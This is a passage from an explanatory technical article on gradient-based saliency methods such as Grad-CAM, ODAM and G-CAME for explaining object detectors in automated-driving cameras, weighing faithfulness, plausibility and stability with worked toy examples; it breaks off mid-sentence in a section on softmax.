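# Gradient-based saliency maps for object detectors in automated driving: how they work and how far they can be relied on

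## How a driving camera's object detector works and what a saliency map shows

An object detector is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a list of detections. Each detection consists of a box around an object, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles run detectors on their camera images many times a second, and other software uses the detections to predict other road users' movements and plan the vehicle's path. The list doesn't include the reasons for each detection. A saliency map is an attempt to explain one output of the network with an image-sized map of numbers showing how much each region of the image contributed to that output. It is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the photograph, with red where the numbers are high.

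A detector might correctly report a pedestrian at a zebra crossing with a confidence of 0.92. An engineer reviewing the frame wants to know whether the score came only from the person's head, trunk and legs or partly from the white stripes, since stripes and pedestrians often appear together in training images. If the stripes contributed to the score, the detector may miss the same person thirty metres further on, where the road has no markings.

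*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) supports this worry with measurements. The researchers took photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, kept the object and swapped the background for another natural one. Across five detectors, the number of missed objects per image rose by 90% to 227%. Lower confidence scores explain little of this increase. On the backgrounds that suited the object least, the share of objects for which the detector produced any candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Because pasting an object into a new scene leaves traces that could affect detection, the researchers also sorted unaltered photographs by how commonly the object and scene go together. The most unusual fifth had 29% to 66% more misses than the middle fifth. None of these photographs were driving frames,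 so the percentages may well differ for a vehicle's camera.

Using context is sometimes appropriate. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a survey, describes a method that combines crossing lines and traffic signals with the pedestrian's own state to estimate whether the person is about to cross, and crossing lines are relevant evidence for that question. A detector can also go wrong by ignoring context. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), a detector reported people printed on the side of a bus as pedestrians, and a commercial driver-assistance camera accepted traffic signs that the researchers had projected onto the leaves of a tree. A saliency map for the bus would presumably have marked the printed person, and this would have been accurate, because a saliency map shows only where in the image the evidence for a detection lay, not whether the detection is correct.

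### From pixels to a list of detections

Most detectors have a backbone, a neck and a head, as Zhao and Chan describe in *ODAM* (2023). The backbone is usually a convolutional network. Each of its layers slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in deeper layers respond to larger arrangements such as a wheel or a pair of legs. A deep layer typically has hundreds of these maps, one per channel. The grids shrink with depth, so one cell may correspond to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, but its activation depends on a much larger region of the image.

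This shrinking makes distant people harder to detect. A pedestrian 32 pixels tall spans four cells on a grid with one cell per 8 pixels, but only one cell on a grid with one per 32. Detectors usually address this with a feature pyramid, which forms the neck of the network. It enlarges the coarse maps from deep layers and merges them with finer maps from earlier layers, giving the next part, the head, fine grids for small objects and coarse grids for large ones. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, note that the pyramid helps most with small objects. The head then turns the maps into detections, each with a score for every class and four coordinates for the box. The highest class score, sometimes combined with a separate estimate of whether any object is present, serves as the confidence score, and the software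 drops detections that score below a fixed threshold.

A one-stage detector does all of this in a single pass over the whole grid. The original YOLO ("You Only Look Once") divides the image into cells, and each cell predicts boxes and class probabilities for objects in its area. SSD, another early design, attaches a set of default boxes of various shapes to the cells of several feature maps and predicts how far to shift and stretch each one. The attraction of one-stage detectors is their speed. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, reports that YOLO runs at up to 155 frames per second but is weak on small or closely spaced objects. The review also lists as an advantage that YOLO's predictions draw on the entire image and so benefit from context. The engineer at the crossing needs to check this use of context.

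A two-stage detector first proposes regions and then examines them. In Faster R-CNN, the standard example, a small region proposal network runs over the feature maps. At every cell, it predicts whether each of a set of reference boxes holds an object of any kind and how to adjust the box's edges. For each promising region, the second stage cuts the matching part out of the shared feature maps, resizes it to a fixed grid, and computes the class scores and refined coordinates from it. Wörmann and colleagues state the common view that two-stage detectors are more accurate and one-stage detectors faster, which fits the older designs better than the newest. Cutting out the region only partly keeps the background from affecting the class score, because every activation inside the region already depends on pixels outside it. Faster R-CNN was the detector with the 227% rise in the background swaps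 by Zlotnikov and colleagues. Detectors built on transformers, such as DETR, form a third family.

Both one-stage and two-stage detectors tend to produce several boxes for the same object, from neighbouring cells or overlapping proposals. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how much two boxes overlap using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

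Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then sorts the detections of each class by confidence and keeps the top one. It goes through the rest in order, discarding any detection whose IoU with one already kept exceeds a threshold (0.5, say) and keeping the others. With that threshold, the two boxes above would count as one object. This is usually correct, but two people walking side by side, one half hidden behind the other, can produce a similar pair of boxes, and Zhao and Chan note that the method's assumption fails in crowded scenes. A pedestrian missing from the final list may therefore have had a good box before suppression, so explaining a miss requires checking the candidates before suppression as well as the final detections.

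### The gradient and Grad-CAM

Every explanation in this family starts with the choice of a target output, the single number to explain, such as the score for the class "pedestrian". The gradient is how much that number changes per small change in a pixel or in an activation, a number computed inside the network. If the gradient of the pedestrian score with respect to one activation is 0.5, then raising the activation from 4.0 to 4.1 raises the score by about 0.05. A negative gradient means that raising the activation lowers the score. Because a network is a long chain of simple operations, a computer can work backwards from the target output and calculate the gradients for all activations in one pass, a process called backpropagation. The gradient describes only small changes, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing the person from the image.

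Researchers have made saliency maps by plotting the gradient for every pixel. These maps are fine-grained but noisy, and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for different classes in one image were nearly identical. Their method instead uses gradients at a deeper layer of the network. They designed it for networks that output scores for a whole image, with no boxes, and it is easiest to follow in an image classifier.

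The method starts from the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its feature maps combine the most meaningful patterns with some remaining sense of place. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$. The score here is the raw one, before the softmax step that converts scores into probabilities, since a probability can rise merely because another class's score has fallen. Backpropagation gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every $A^k_{ij}$. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each channel, which leaves one weight per channel:

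$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A channel with a large positive weight is one whose activations, taken over the image as a whole, push the class score up. The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets negative sums to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to keep only the evidence for the class, because without it their maps sometimes spread onto objects of other classes. The resulting map is as coarse as the feature maps, which are 14 by 14 cells in the VGG network they used. The last step enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1.

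This last step can lead readers to misread the map in two ways. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth contour that seems to follow a shoulder or a leg comes from the interpolation. The rescaling also sets the strongest cell of any map to 1, so a map based on faint evidence looks as vivid as one based on strong evidence.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a toy classifier has only two channels of four cells each, and a single linear layer turns the activations into the pedestrian score. The gradient in each cell is then the layer's weight for that cell. Channel 1 responds to upright body shapes and channel 2 to pale stripes.

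| Cell | Channel 1 activation | Channel 1 gradient | Channel 2 activation | Channel 2 gradient | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The gradients of channel 1 average 0.3 and those of channel 2 average −0.1. In the lower left cell the weighted sum is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives the values of the other cells. Dividing by the largest value gives 1 for the upper left, 0.42 for the lower left and 0 for the right-hand side. As an engineer would hope, the overlay is brightest on the person's upper body, dimmer on the legs and dark on the stripes to the right.

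### Faithful, plausible and stable maps

Whether the engineer should be glad depends on the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, described for language-processing systems and which applies to images with little change. Faithfulness is the degree to which a saliency map marks the regions the detector relied on. Plausibility is the degree to which the map looks right to a person. Neither implies the other. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that plausibility also varies with the viewer's knowledge and bias. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but they cannot measure faithfulness that way, because people would already need to know what the detector relied on, which is what the map is meant to show.

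A second toy classifier has gradients of 0.8 and 0.4 in the upper cells of channel 1, −0.1 and −0.3 in the upper cells of channel 2, and zero in the lower cells of both. The averages are again 0.3 and −0.1, so the same activations give the same map, including the 0.42 at the lower left. But this classifier's score does not depend on the lower row, so the map incorrectly shows that cell as important.

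*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that cannot affect a classifier's output. The researchers trained a VGG-like classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with some of its connections permanently set to zero so that the bottom 24% of the image had no effect on the output. The correct class was still among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network with its connections intact. They then made test images with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the bottom strip. Grad-CAM marked the strip, and a viewer who saw both animals highlighted would have no reason to suspect an error. On a scale from 0 (no marking in the strip) to 100 (all marking in the strip), Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on spliced photographs and 21.6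 on computer-generated images. The correct score was 0 for both. The scale compares root sums of squares, so these scores are not percentages of the map's total.

Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the gradients in each channel. The method generalises an older one, class activation mapping, which applies only to networks that average each feature map before the final layer. In those networks the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging loses nothing. In other networks it can lose the information the engineer needs. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposes multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell. In one of its examples, Grad-CAM marks only a potted plant, while HiResCAM shows that the score for "potted plant" also drew on other parts of the scene. If a detector's pedestrian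 score drew on white stripes in the same way, Grad-CAM would mark only the pedestrian and the engineer would miss the problem. The paper's guarantee of faithfulness holds for classifiers that end in one fully connected layer, which detectors generally do not. In the masked network, the cell-by-cell map correctly scored 0 on the dead strip, but it was blank over 61% of the image when only 24% had no influence.

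Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge reads an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending. Any explanation simplifies the network and will be wrong for some inputs, so they ask for explanations that are faithful enough for a given use and kind of input, rather than perfectly faithful. There is no settled way to establish how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open validation problem for language models, since researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and the proxies they use rest on different assumptions.

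Stability is the degree to which the map stays the same when the image or the model changes in ways that should not matter, such as slight sensor noise or the step from one video frame to the next. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes that if a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, its reasoning was similar, and so the explanations should be too. This assumption links stability to faithfulness. Under it, a map that jumps from the pedestrian to the kerb between two almost identical frames, with the score unchanged, is suspect. Stability is weaker evidence for a map's faithfulness than instability is against it, because a method that marked the centre of every image would be perfectly stable.

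Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad list debugging, legal compliance and contesting automated decisions among the uses of explanations. In the vehicle industry, four groups want saliency maps for different purposes. Developers look for shortcuts, such as the crossing stripes, so they can change the training data before the next version. Testers, who have more recorded driving than they can watch, could use maps to sort failures by apparent cause and to choose which scenes to stage on a test track. An assessor, who judges the manufacturer's safety case against the relevant standards, would treat a map as one piece of evidence and would need to know how faithful the method is for that detector. An accident investigator works backwards from a single event and needs the recorded image and the exact version of the network to compute a map. The investigator is also asking about one particular person, and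 if several people are at the kerb, Grad-CAM's map for the class "person" marks all of them.

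## From a map for a class to a map for one detected object

A detector gives every detection its own pedestrian score, and Grad-CAM can explain that score instead of a score for the whole image. The map still marks everyone at the kerb, though, not just the person in that detection. The gradients differ from one detection to the next, but Grad-CAM averages them over the whole grid before using them, which discards their locations.

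Suppose one channel responds to upright bodies and its feature map has 2 by 2 cells. Two pedestrians stand side by side, one in each upper cell, and both cells have an activation of 4. The lower cells show empty road and have activations of 0. The target output is the first pedestrian's detection score, and its gradient is 0.8 in that pedestrian's cell and 0 in the other three.

Grad-CAM's weight for this channel is the average gradient, (0.8 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.2. The method multiplies the whole feature map by this weight, so both pedestrians get 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which becomes 1 after rescaling. If the investigator asks about the second pedestrian instead, the gradient of 0.8 moves to the other upper cell, but the average and the map stay the same. Multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell for the first pedestrian's detection gives 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 at the first pedestrian and 0 × 4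 = 0 at the second.

The problem remains in a real layer, which has hundreds of channels. For a given target output, Grad-CAM gives the same value to cells with the same activations. Two people in similar coats and poses have similar activations, so they appear about equally bright on the map.

Zhao and Chan tested how much this matters to a viewer. For each method, ten people each looked at 15 saliency maps for photographs from CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded scenes, and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. They chose the right person for 14.2% of the Grad-CAM maps and for 94.0% of the maps from ODAM, the method Zhao and Chan propose. The test measures only whether a viewer can identify the object, which is possible even if the map is wrong about which parts of the image produced the score.

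### Multiplying cell by cell

ODAM, short for gradient-weighted Object Detector Activation Maps, keeps a separate weight for every cell of every channel. With $Y$ for the target output and $A^k$ for the feature map of channel $k$, the map is

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big) \circ A^k\Big)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. $\Phi$ smooths the gradients by replacing each one with a weighted average of the gradients around it, using a Gaussian kernel whose size depends on the size of the predicted box. $Y$ can be the detection's class score, one of its box coordinates, or any other number that has a gradient. Without the smoothing, this is the product that Draelos and Carin proposed for classifiers in HiResCAM, applied to a single detection.

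The formula treats the target output as a weighted sum of the activations. The layers between the feature maps and that output are usually nonlinear, so each product only approximates what its cell contributed.

Zhao and Chan smooth the gradients because raw ones are noisy, but smoothing can make the map highlight neighbouring objects too. Suppose it leaves 0.6 of the gradient in the first pedestrian's cell and moves 0.1 into the second's. The first pedestrian then gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and the second gets 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, even though the score doesn't depend on the second pedestrian's cell.

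Zhao and Chan's measurements also show leakage. In the CrowdHuman scenes, on average, 56.9% of the saliency inside people's boxes lay in the boxes of people other than the target, compared with 91.4% for Grad-CAM. Some of this is unavoidable because boxes in a crowd overlap, and some may be accurate, since a detector can use one person's features when scoring another. An investigator can find out how much of the leakage comes from the smoothing by computing the map again without it.

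Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, developed almost the same formula at about the same time and called it FullGrad-CAM:

$$F = \sum_m \mu\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial Y_m}{\partial A^k} \circ A^k\Big)\Big)$$

Here $m$ runs over all detections in the image, and $\mu$ rescales each detection's map to the range 0 to 1. There is no smoothing. Liu and colleagues add the maps together to compare the result with where people look when searching a driving scene for vehicles. The sum again marks everyone at the kerb, so the investigator would keep only the map for one value of $m$.

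A variant, FullGrad-CAM++, sets negative gradients to zero before the multiplication, which can make weak evidence look strong. If one channel contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 in a cell and another contributes −0.6 × 3 = −1.8, FullGrad-CAM gives the cell 0.2 and FullGrad-CAM++ gives it 2.0.

To test both versions, Liu and colleagues trained a YOLO detector and Faster R-CNN on 69,400 images from BDD-100K, a collection of driving scenes. They recorded the eye movements of 49 people on one set of 160 images and 27 people on another. They also ran an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the most salient, and measures how fast the target output rises. In most comparisons, maps of where people had looked did better than the gradient-based maps, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked.

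The two papers also report conflicting results, which remain unexplained. On COCO, FullGrad-CAM did worse than plain Grad-CAM in the tests by Liu and colleagues, while ODAM did better than Grad-CAM in those by Zhao and Chan. Smoothing is the main difference between the FullGrad-CAM and ODAM formulas and may be the reason, but the teams also used different detectors and test procedures.

### Adding a spatial weight to Grad-CAM

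Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, published in 2022, keeps the averaged weight and corrects the result with a second factor. Yamauchi (2024), in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, gives its formula, where $\alpha_k$ is Grad-CAM's average gradient for channel $k$:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k \circ S^k\Big), \qquad S^k = \frac{|\partial Y/\partial A^k|}{\max |\partial Y/\partial A^k|}$$

Each value in the space map $S^k$ is the absolute value of the gradient at that cell, divided by the largest absolute value in the channel. In the two-pedestrian example, the map is 1 in the first pedestrian's cell and 0 elsewhere, so the method gives 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 0.8 for the first pedestrian and 0 for the second.

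Ignoring the sign causes errors when a neighbour lowers the detection's score. Suppose the gradient in the second pedestrian's cell is −0.4, so that raising the activation there lowers the first pedestrian's score. The average falls to 0.1 and the space map is 0.5 in that cell, which gives the second pedestrian 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This is half the first pedestrian's value, and it appears on the map as support for the detection. The cell-by-cell product is −1.6, which ReLU sets to 0.

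Yamauchi focused on a different weakness, that the map often covers only part of the evidence. Averaging the gradients gives a small weight to a channel that responds to something small. A gradient of 0.8 averages 0.08 if it fills ten cells out of 100, but only 0.008 if it fills one. For a detected teddy bear, the 2022 method marked little more than an area near the nose.

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, $\sum_{ij} a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\partial Y/\partial A^k_{ij})$. It adapts the coefficients from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM for classifiers:

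$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2M^k_{ij}\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv} M^k_{uv}\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

The mask $M^k$ is 1 where the detector takes its features for this detection and 0 elsewhere. The 1s cover the region that the second stage crops in Faster R-CNN, and the default box in SSD. With these weights, the teddy bear's eyes and ears also appear in the map.

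The formula needs second and third derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a raw score from linear layers and ReLUs. The target output therefore has to pass through a smooth nonlinear function, such as softmax, for the coefficients to be meaningful. The derivation also assumes that the score depends only on features inside the mask. This largely holds for the second stage of Faster R-CNN, the only detector in Yamauchi's experiments, but is less certain for one-stage designs. The new version keeps the earlier version's space map, so it can still show evidence against a detection as evidence for it.

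### Multiplying by a Gaussian around the object

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, take a more direct route. Their method computes Grad-CAM's weighted feature maps and multiplies each one by a Gaussian mask, a smooth bump that is 1 at the object's centre and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k \in P} G_k \circ \alpha_k A^k - \sum_{k \in N} G_k \circ |\alpha_k| A^k\Big)$$

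$P$ is the set of channels with a positive average gradient, $N$ is the set with a negative one, and $G_k$ is the Gaussian for channel $k$. The published formula omits the absolute value around $\alpha_k$ in the second sum. Taken literally, it would subtract a negative number and count evidence against the detection as evidence for it, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that the second sum should lower the map.

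The gradient determines the centre of the Gaussian. In a one-stage detector such as YOLOX, the last step from feature map to score uses a single cell, so only that cell has a nonzero gradient, and it becomes the centre. In Faster R-CNN, the gradient covers many cells, so in *Efficient and Concise Explanations for Object Detection with Gaussian-Class Activation Mapping Explainer*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use the cell with the highest gradient, because they expect relevant features to lie around it.

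The width comes from a separate formula, for an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels and a feature map of $h$ by $w$ cells:

$$\sigma = \log|\alpha_k| \cdot \log\sqrt{\frac{HW}{hw}} \cdot \frac{3}{\lfloor(\sqrt{hw}-1)/2\rfloor}$$

The mask's width doesn't depend on the size of the predicted box. With natural logarithms, a 640 by 640 image, an 80 by 80 grid and an average gradient of 0.001 give a width of about 1.1 cells, or 9 pixels (the sign of $\sigma$ has no effect, since the Gaussian uses its square). An average gradient ten times weaker gives about 12 pixels. The mask gets wider as the gradient gets weaker, which is hard to justify if the width is meant to reflect importance. On a 20 by 20 grid, an average gradient of 0.001 gives about 255 pixels.

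The main objection to G-CAME is that its Gaussian mask centres the map on the object regardless of which parts of the image the detector used. Suppose a pedestrian's score in Faster R-CNN depends partly on crossing stripes three cells from the centre, and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of one cell. The mask keeps about 1% of the value in the stripes' cell. An engineer would see a bright patch on the pedestrian and wrongly conclude that the stripes played no part.

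Evidence outside the box matters in practice. In one of Zhao and Chan's examples, a person is repairing a wheel on the ground near two parked motorcycles, and the detector reports a third motorcycle on top of the person. Their map traces this false detection to features of the parked motorcycles. A narrow Gaussian centred on the person would have removed most of this evidence from the map.

Parts of *G-CAME* could serve as a reply to the objection, though the paper does not address it directly. The Gaussian's centre depends on the gradient, not the predicted box, so its placement does come from the detector. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the maps changed when they replaced trained weights with random ones, so the map depends on what the detector has learned. Neither point shows that the region outside the Gaussian was unimportant. In their own test, removing the pixels highlighted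 by D-RISE, a slower method that masks parts of the image, lowered confidence by 42.3%, compared with 36.8% for G-CAME.

The objection changes for one-stage detectors. If only one cell at the chosen layer affects the score, any influence of the stripes has already entered that cell's activation through earlier layers, so a cell-by-cell product at this layer could not show the stripes either. The Gaussian then adds to the map rather than hiding part of it, because it marks a patch of several cells when only one of them affects the score at that layer.

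The table compares the methods on the two-pedestrian example, with the first pedestrian's brightness rescaled to 1. A faithful map for this channel would give the second pedestrian 0 in both cases, because the map is meant to show only positive evidence.

| Method | Second pedestrian, gradient 0 | Second pedestrian, gradient −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 |
| ODAM without smoothing | 0 | 0 |
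| FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++, one detection | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.5 |
| G-CAME, width of one cell | 0.61 | 0.61 |

G-CAME's result depends entirely on the distance between the two pedestrians. If they were two cells apart, the second would have a value of 0.14, even with the same detector.

### Training the detector to give separate maps

Odam-Train changes the detector instead of the formula for computing the map. Zhao and Chan noticed that the maps for neighbouring people overlap in crowds, so they added two terms to the training objective to reduce the overlap. During training, Odam-Train computes an ODAM map for every candidate box that matches a labelled person and uses the map from the best-fitting box as that person's reference map, $H_{\text{best}}$.

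The consistency loss asks that the other candidates for the same person have maps like the reference, and the separation loss asks that candidates for other people have different ones:

$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum -\log\cos(H_{\text{best}}, H_{\text{same}}), \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = \sum -\log\big(1 - \cos(H_{\text{best}}, H_{\text{other}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps with no nonzero cells in common. For the two pedestrians, Grad-CAM's maps are identical, so the separation loss would be infinite and no training could reduce it. The smoothed ODAM maps, each with 2.4 on one person and 0.4 on the other, have a cosine of 0.32 and a separation loss of 0.39. Training adds both losses, divided by the number of map pairs, to the detector's usual loss.

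Neither loss measures which pixels the detector needs, so training with them could make the maps more plausible without making them more faithful. Training can lower both losses by making the detector stop using features from neighbouring objects. It can also lower them by making earlier layers move information from the surroundings into the object's own cells, before the layer at which Odam-Train computes the maps. The maps would look equally tidy in both cases.

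Odam-Train seems to make the maps more plausible to viewers without making them more faithful to the detector. After Odam-Train, viewers' average confidence in picking out the right person rose from 4.62 to 4.78 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy barely changed. Faithfulness scores fell slightly. In the deletion test, which removes the most salient pixels first and measures how fast the target output falls, the area under the curve rose from 72.68 to 74.45, where lower is better. If the detector had come to rely on the marked person alone, removing that person's pixels should have lowered the output faster.

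This evidence is limited because Odam-Train produces a different detector, so the two figures come from different networks. Zhao and Chan describe a trade-off between faithfulness and telling objects apart, since a map that separates objects perfectly leaves out context. A more direct check would be to repeat Zlotnikov and colleagues' background swaps on the detector before and after Odam-Train. If the retrained detector missed just as many objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, its tidier maps would not show that it still relied on context.

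Liu and colleagues trained the map without changing the detector. Their method, HAG-XAI, has eight adjustable parameters that control the smoothing and the scaling of positive and negative values, and they fitted these to make the maps resemble records of where people looked. For image classifiers, the maps became more plausible but in most cases slightly less faithful. For detectors, plausibility and faithfulness both improved, except on the deletion test for Faster R-CNN, which they consider unreliable for such fragmented maps. Fitting a map to human expectations can therefore help or harm its faithfulness, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. Because the detector is unchanged, that test compares two maps of the same network.

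### Using the maps to remove duplicate boxes

Separate maps have a use that doesn't depend on anyone looking at them. Where ordinary NMS looks only at how much two boxes overlap, Odam-NMS also compares the ODAM maps of the two detections. It shrinks the maps to a common size and calculates their correlation, which is close to 1 when they mark the same places. It then applies two rules:

- If the IoU is at or above 0.5, the lower-scoring box is a duplicate only if the correlation is above 0.2.
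- If the IoU is below 0.5, the lower-scoring box is still a duplicate if the correlation is above 0.8.

The first rule keeps a half-hidden pedestrian's box, which ordinary NMS would delete. The second removes a badly placed extra box around someone the detector has already found.

On CrowdHuman, Zhao and Chan measured the share of heavily overlapping people that remained in the final list. With FCOS, a one-stage detector, the share rose from 61.6% under ordinary NMS to 75.1% with Odam-Train and Odam-NMS together. Odam-NMS alone reached 72.1%, so most of the gain came from comparing maps. Without Odam-Train, however, there were also many more false detections at the thresholds above, and reducing them required stricter thresholds. The gain for Faster R-CNN was smaller, from 64.2% to 68.2%.

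These results show that the maps carry real information about which object a detection belongs to, though not that they are faithful.

Odam-NMS slows detection, which matters in a vehicle. It raised FCOS's processing time on a desktop graphics card from 0.114 to 0.178 seconds per image, so the detector handled fewer than six images per second. The second rule can also delete a real pedestrian whose map resembles a neighbour's. An explanation method that feeds into the list of detections is part of the perception system, so an error in it can cause a missed detection.

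### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Xia, Zhao and Chan (2025), in *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map*, leave the detector as it is and reduce leakage by subtraction. They compute an unsmoothed ODAM map for each detection, combining the maps for its class score and its four box coordinates by taking the highest value in each cell. From the target's map $\hat{H}_i$ they subtract the highest value that any other detection's map has in the same cell:

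$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat{H}_i - \max_{n \neq i} \hat{H}_n\big)$$

The subtraction leaves the features that mattered more to this object than to any other. In a photograph of two overlapping cows, ODAM's map for one cow spreads onto the other, but the difference map stays almost entirely on the target cow. Difference maps can also show how detectors differ. In a picture of a person on a horse, FCOS and the transformer detector DETR used the rider's legs mainly to detect the person, while Faster R-CNN used them about equally to detect the person and the horse.

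The difference map would be a poor choice for an engineer looking for shortcuts. If the crossing stripes have a value of 0.5 in both pedestrians' maps, the subtraction leaves 0 and hides the shared reliance on the stripes. The result also depends on which other objects the detector found, so raising the confidence threshold can change a pedestrian's difference map even when that pedestrian's own detection stays the same. Xia and colleagues present the difference map as a complement to ordinary instance-specific maps, and the engineer would need both.

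Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, criticise the premise, shared by all these formulas, that each pixel or cell can have a separate score. They argue that detectors combine several features to recognise an object, so a method that ignores these combinations can miss important cues or pick up spurious ones. They propose a method based on game theory, which offers ways to divide a joint result among its contributors.

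A gradient can miss one of two features that a score needs together. Suppose a pedestrian's score equals the smaller of two activations, 4 for the head and 3 for the legs. The gradient is 1 for the legs and 0 for the head, because a small change to the head's activation has no effect on the score. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 3 for the legs and 0 for the head, yet covering either one so that its activation falls to 0 would reduce the score to 0.

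## How gradients pass through one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

With any formula for an instance-specific map, the engineer must choose the target output $Y$ and the layer that supplies the feature maps $A^k$. Both choices are easy in an image classifier, which has one score per class and an obvious last convolutional layer. They are harder in a detector, which computes thousands of candidate scores, discards most of them, and may detect a distant pedestrian from different feature maps than a nearby one. One detection can therefore have several quite different maps, all correctly computed. A map in a test report is of little use unless the report also states which score and layer it came from.

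### Getting past non-maximum suppression

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) either keeps a box or removes it. A small change to a pixel usually leaves these decisions the same, so their gradient is zero, and it is undefined where a decision flips. But NMS doesn't alter the scores of the boxes it keeps. The software can therefore run the detector as usual, find the candidate that became the final detection, and backpropagate from its raw score, treating the decision to keep it as fixed. This requires storing where each detection came from, such as its pyramid level, cell and reference box.

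*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) computes gradients in two ways. The first method is for RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. It finds the reference boxes with class scores above a threshold and starts the backward pass at the raw class score. This also gives access to scores for classes that the detector didn't report, but the code works only for RetinaNet. The second method starts from the final outputs of Detectron2, a software library for object detection, and works for both RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. It averages the pixel gradients over 20 copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

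The noise can change which candidate survives, so Gwon and Howell matched detections between copies using an IoU threshold of 0.7. Matched boxes may still come from different cells or pyramid levels, and the average then mixes the explanations of different candidates. To explain one candidate, an engineer can instead read the same cell and reference box in every copy.

Access to the candidate boxes also helps an engineer investigate a missed pedestrian. If NMS removed a good box, the engineer can compute a map for that box's raw score and see what evidence the detector had for the person. The IoU and the score of the box that NMS kept fully explain the removal, so no map is needed for that step. If no candidate scored well, the engineer can pick the one that best fits the person's true outline. Its map will show whatever weak evidence there was, but rescaling the map will make that evidence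 look strong.

### Before or after the sigmoid or softmax

Many one-stage detectors convert each raw class score $z$ into a probability $s$ with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradients before and after this step differ only by a factor:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A} = s(1-s)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A}$$

The factor is the same for every cell, so rescaling the map removes it. The choice between the confidence and the raw score matters when someone compares or adds maps without rescaling them. The factor is about 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5, so the more confident detection would have the fainter map. Taking the gradient of the raw score avoids this.

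A softmax, which Faster R-CNN and the original DETR use, makes a real difference to the map. It divides a total probability of 1 among all the classes and "background", so the probability $p_c$ of class $c$ depends on every raw score:

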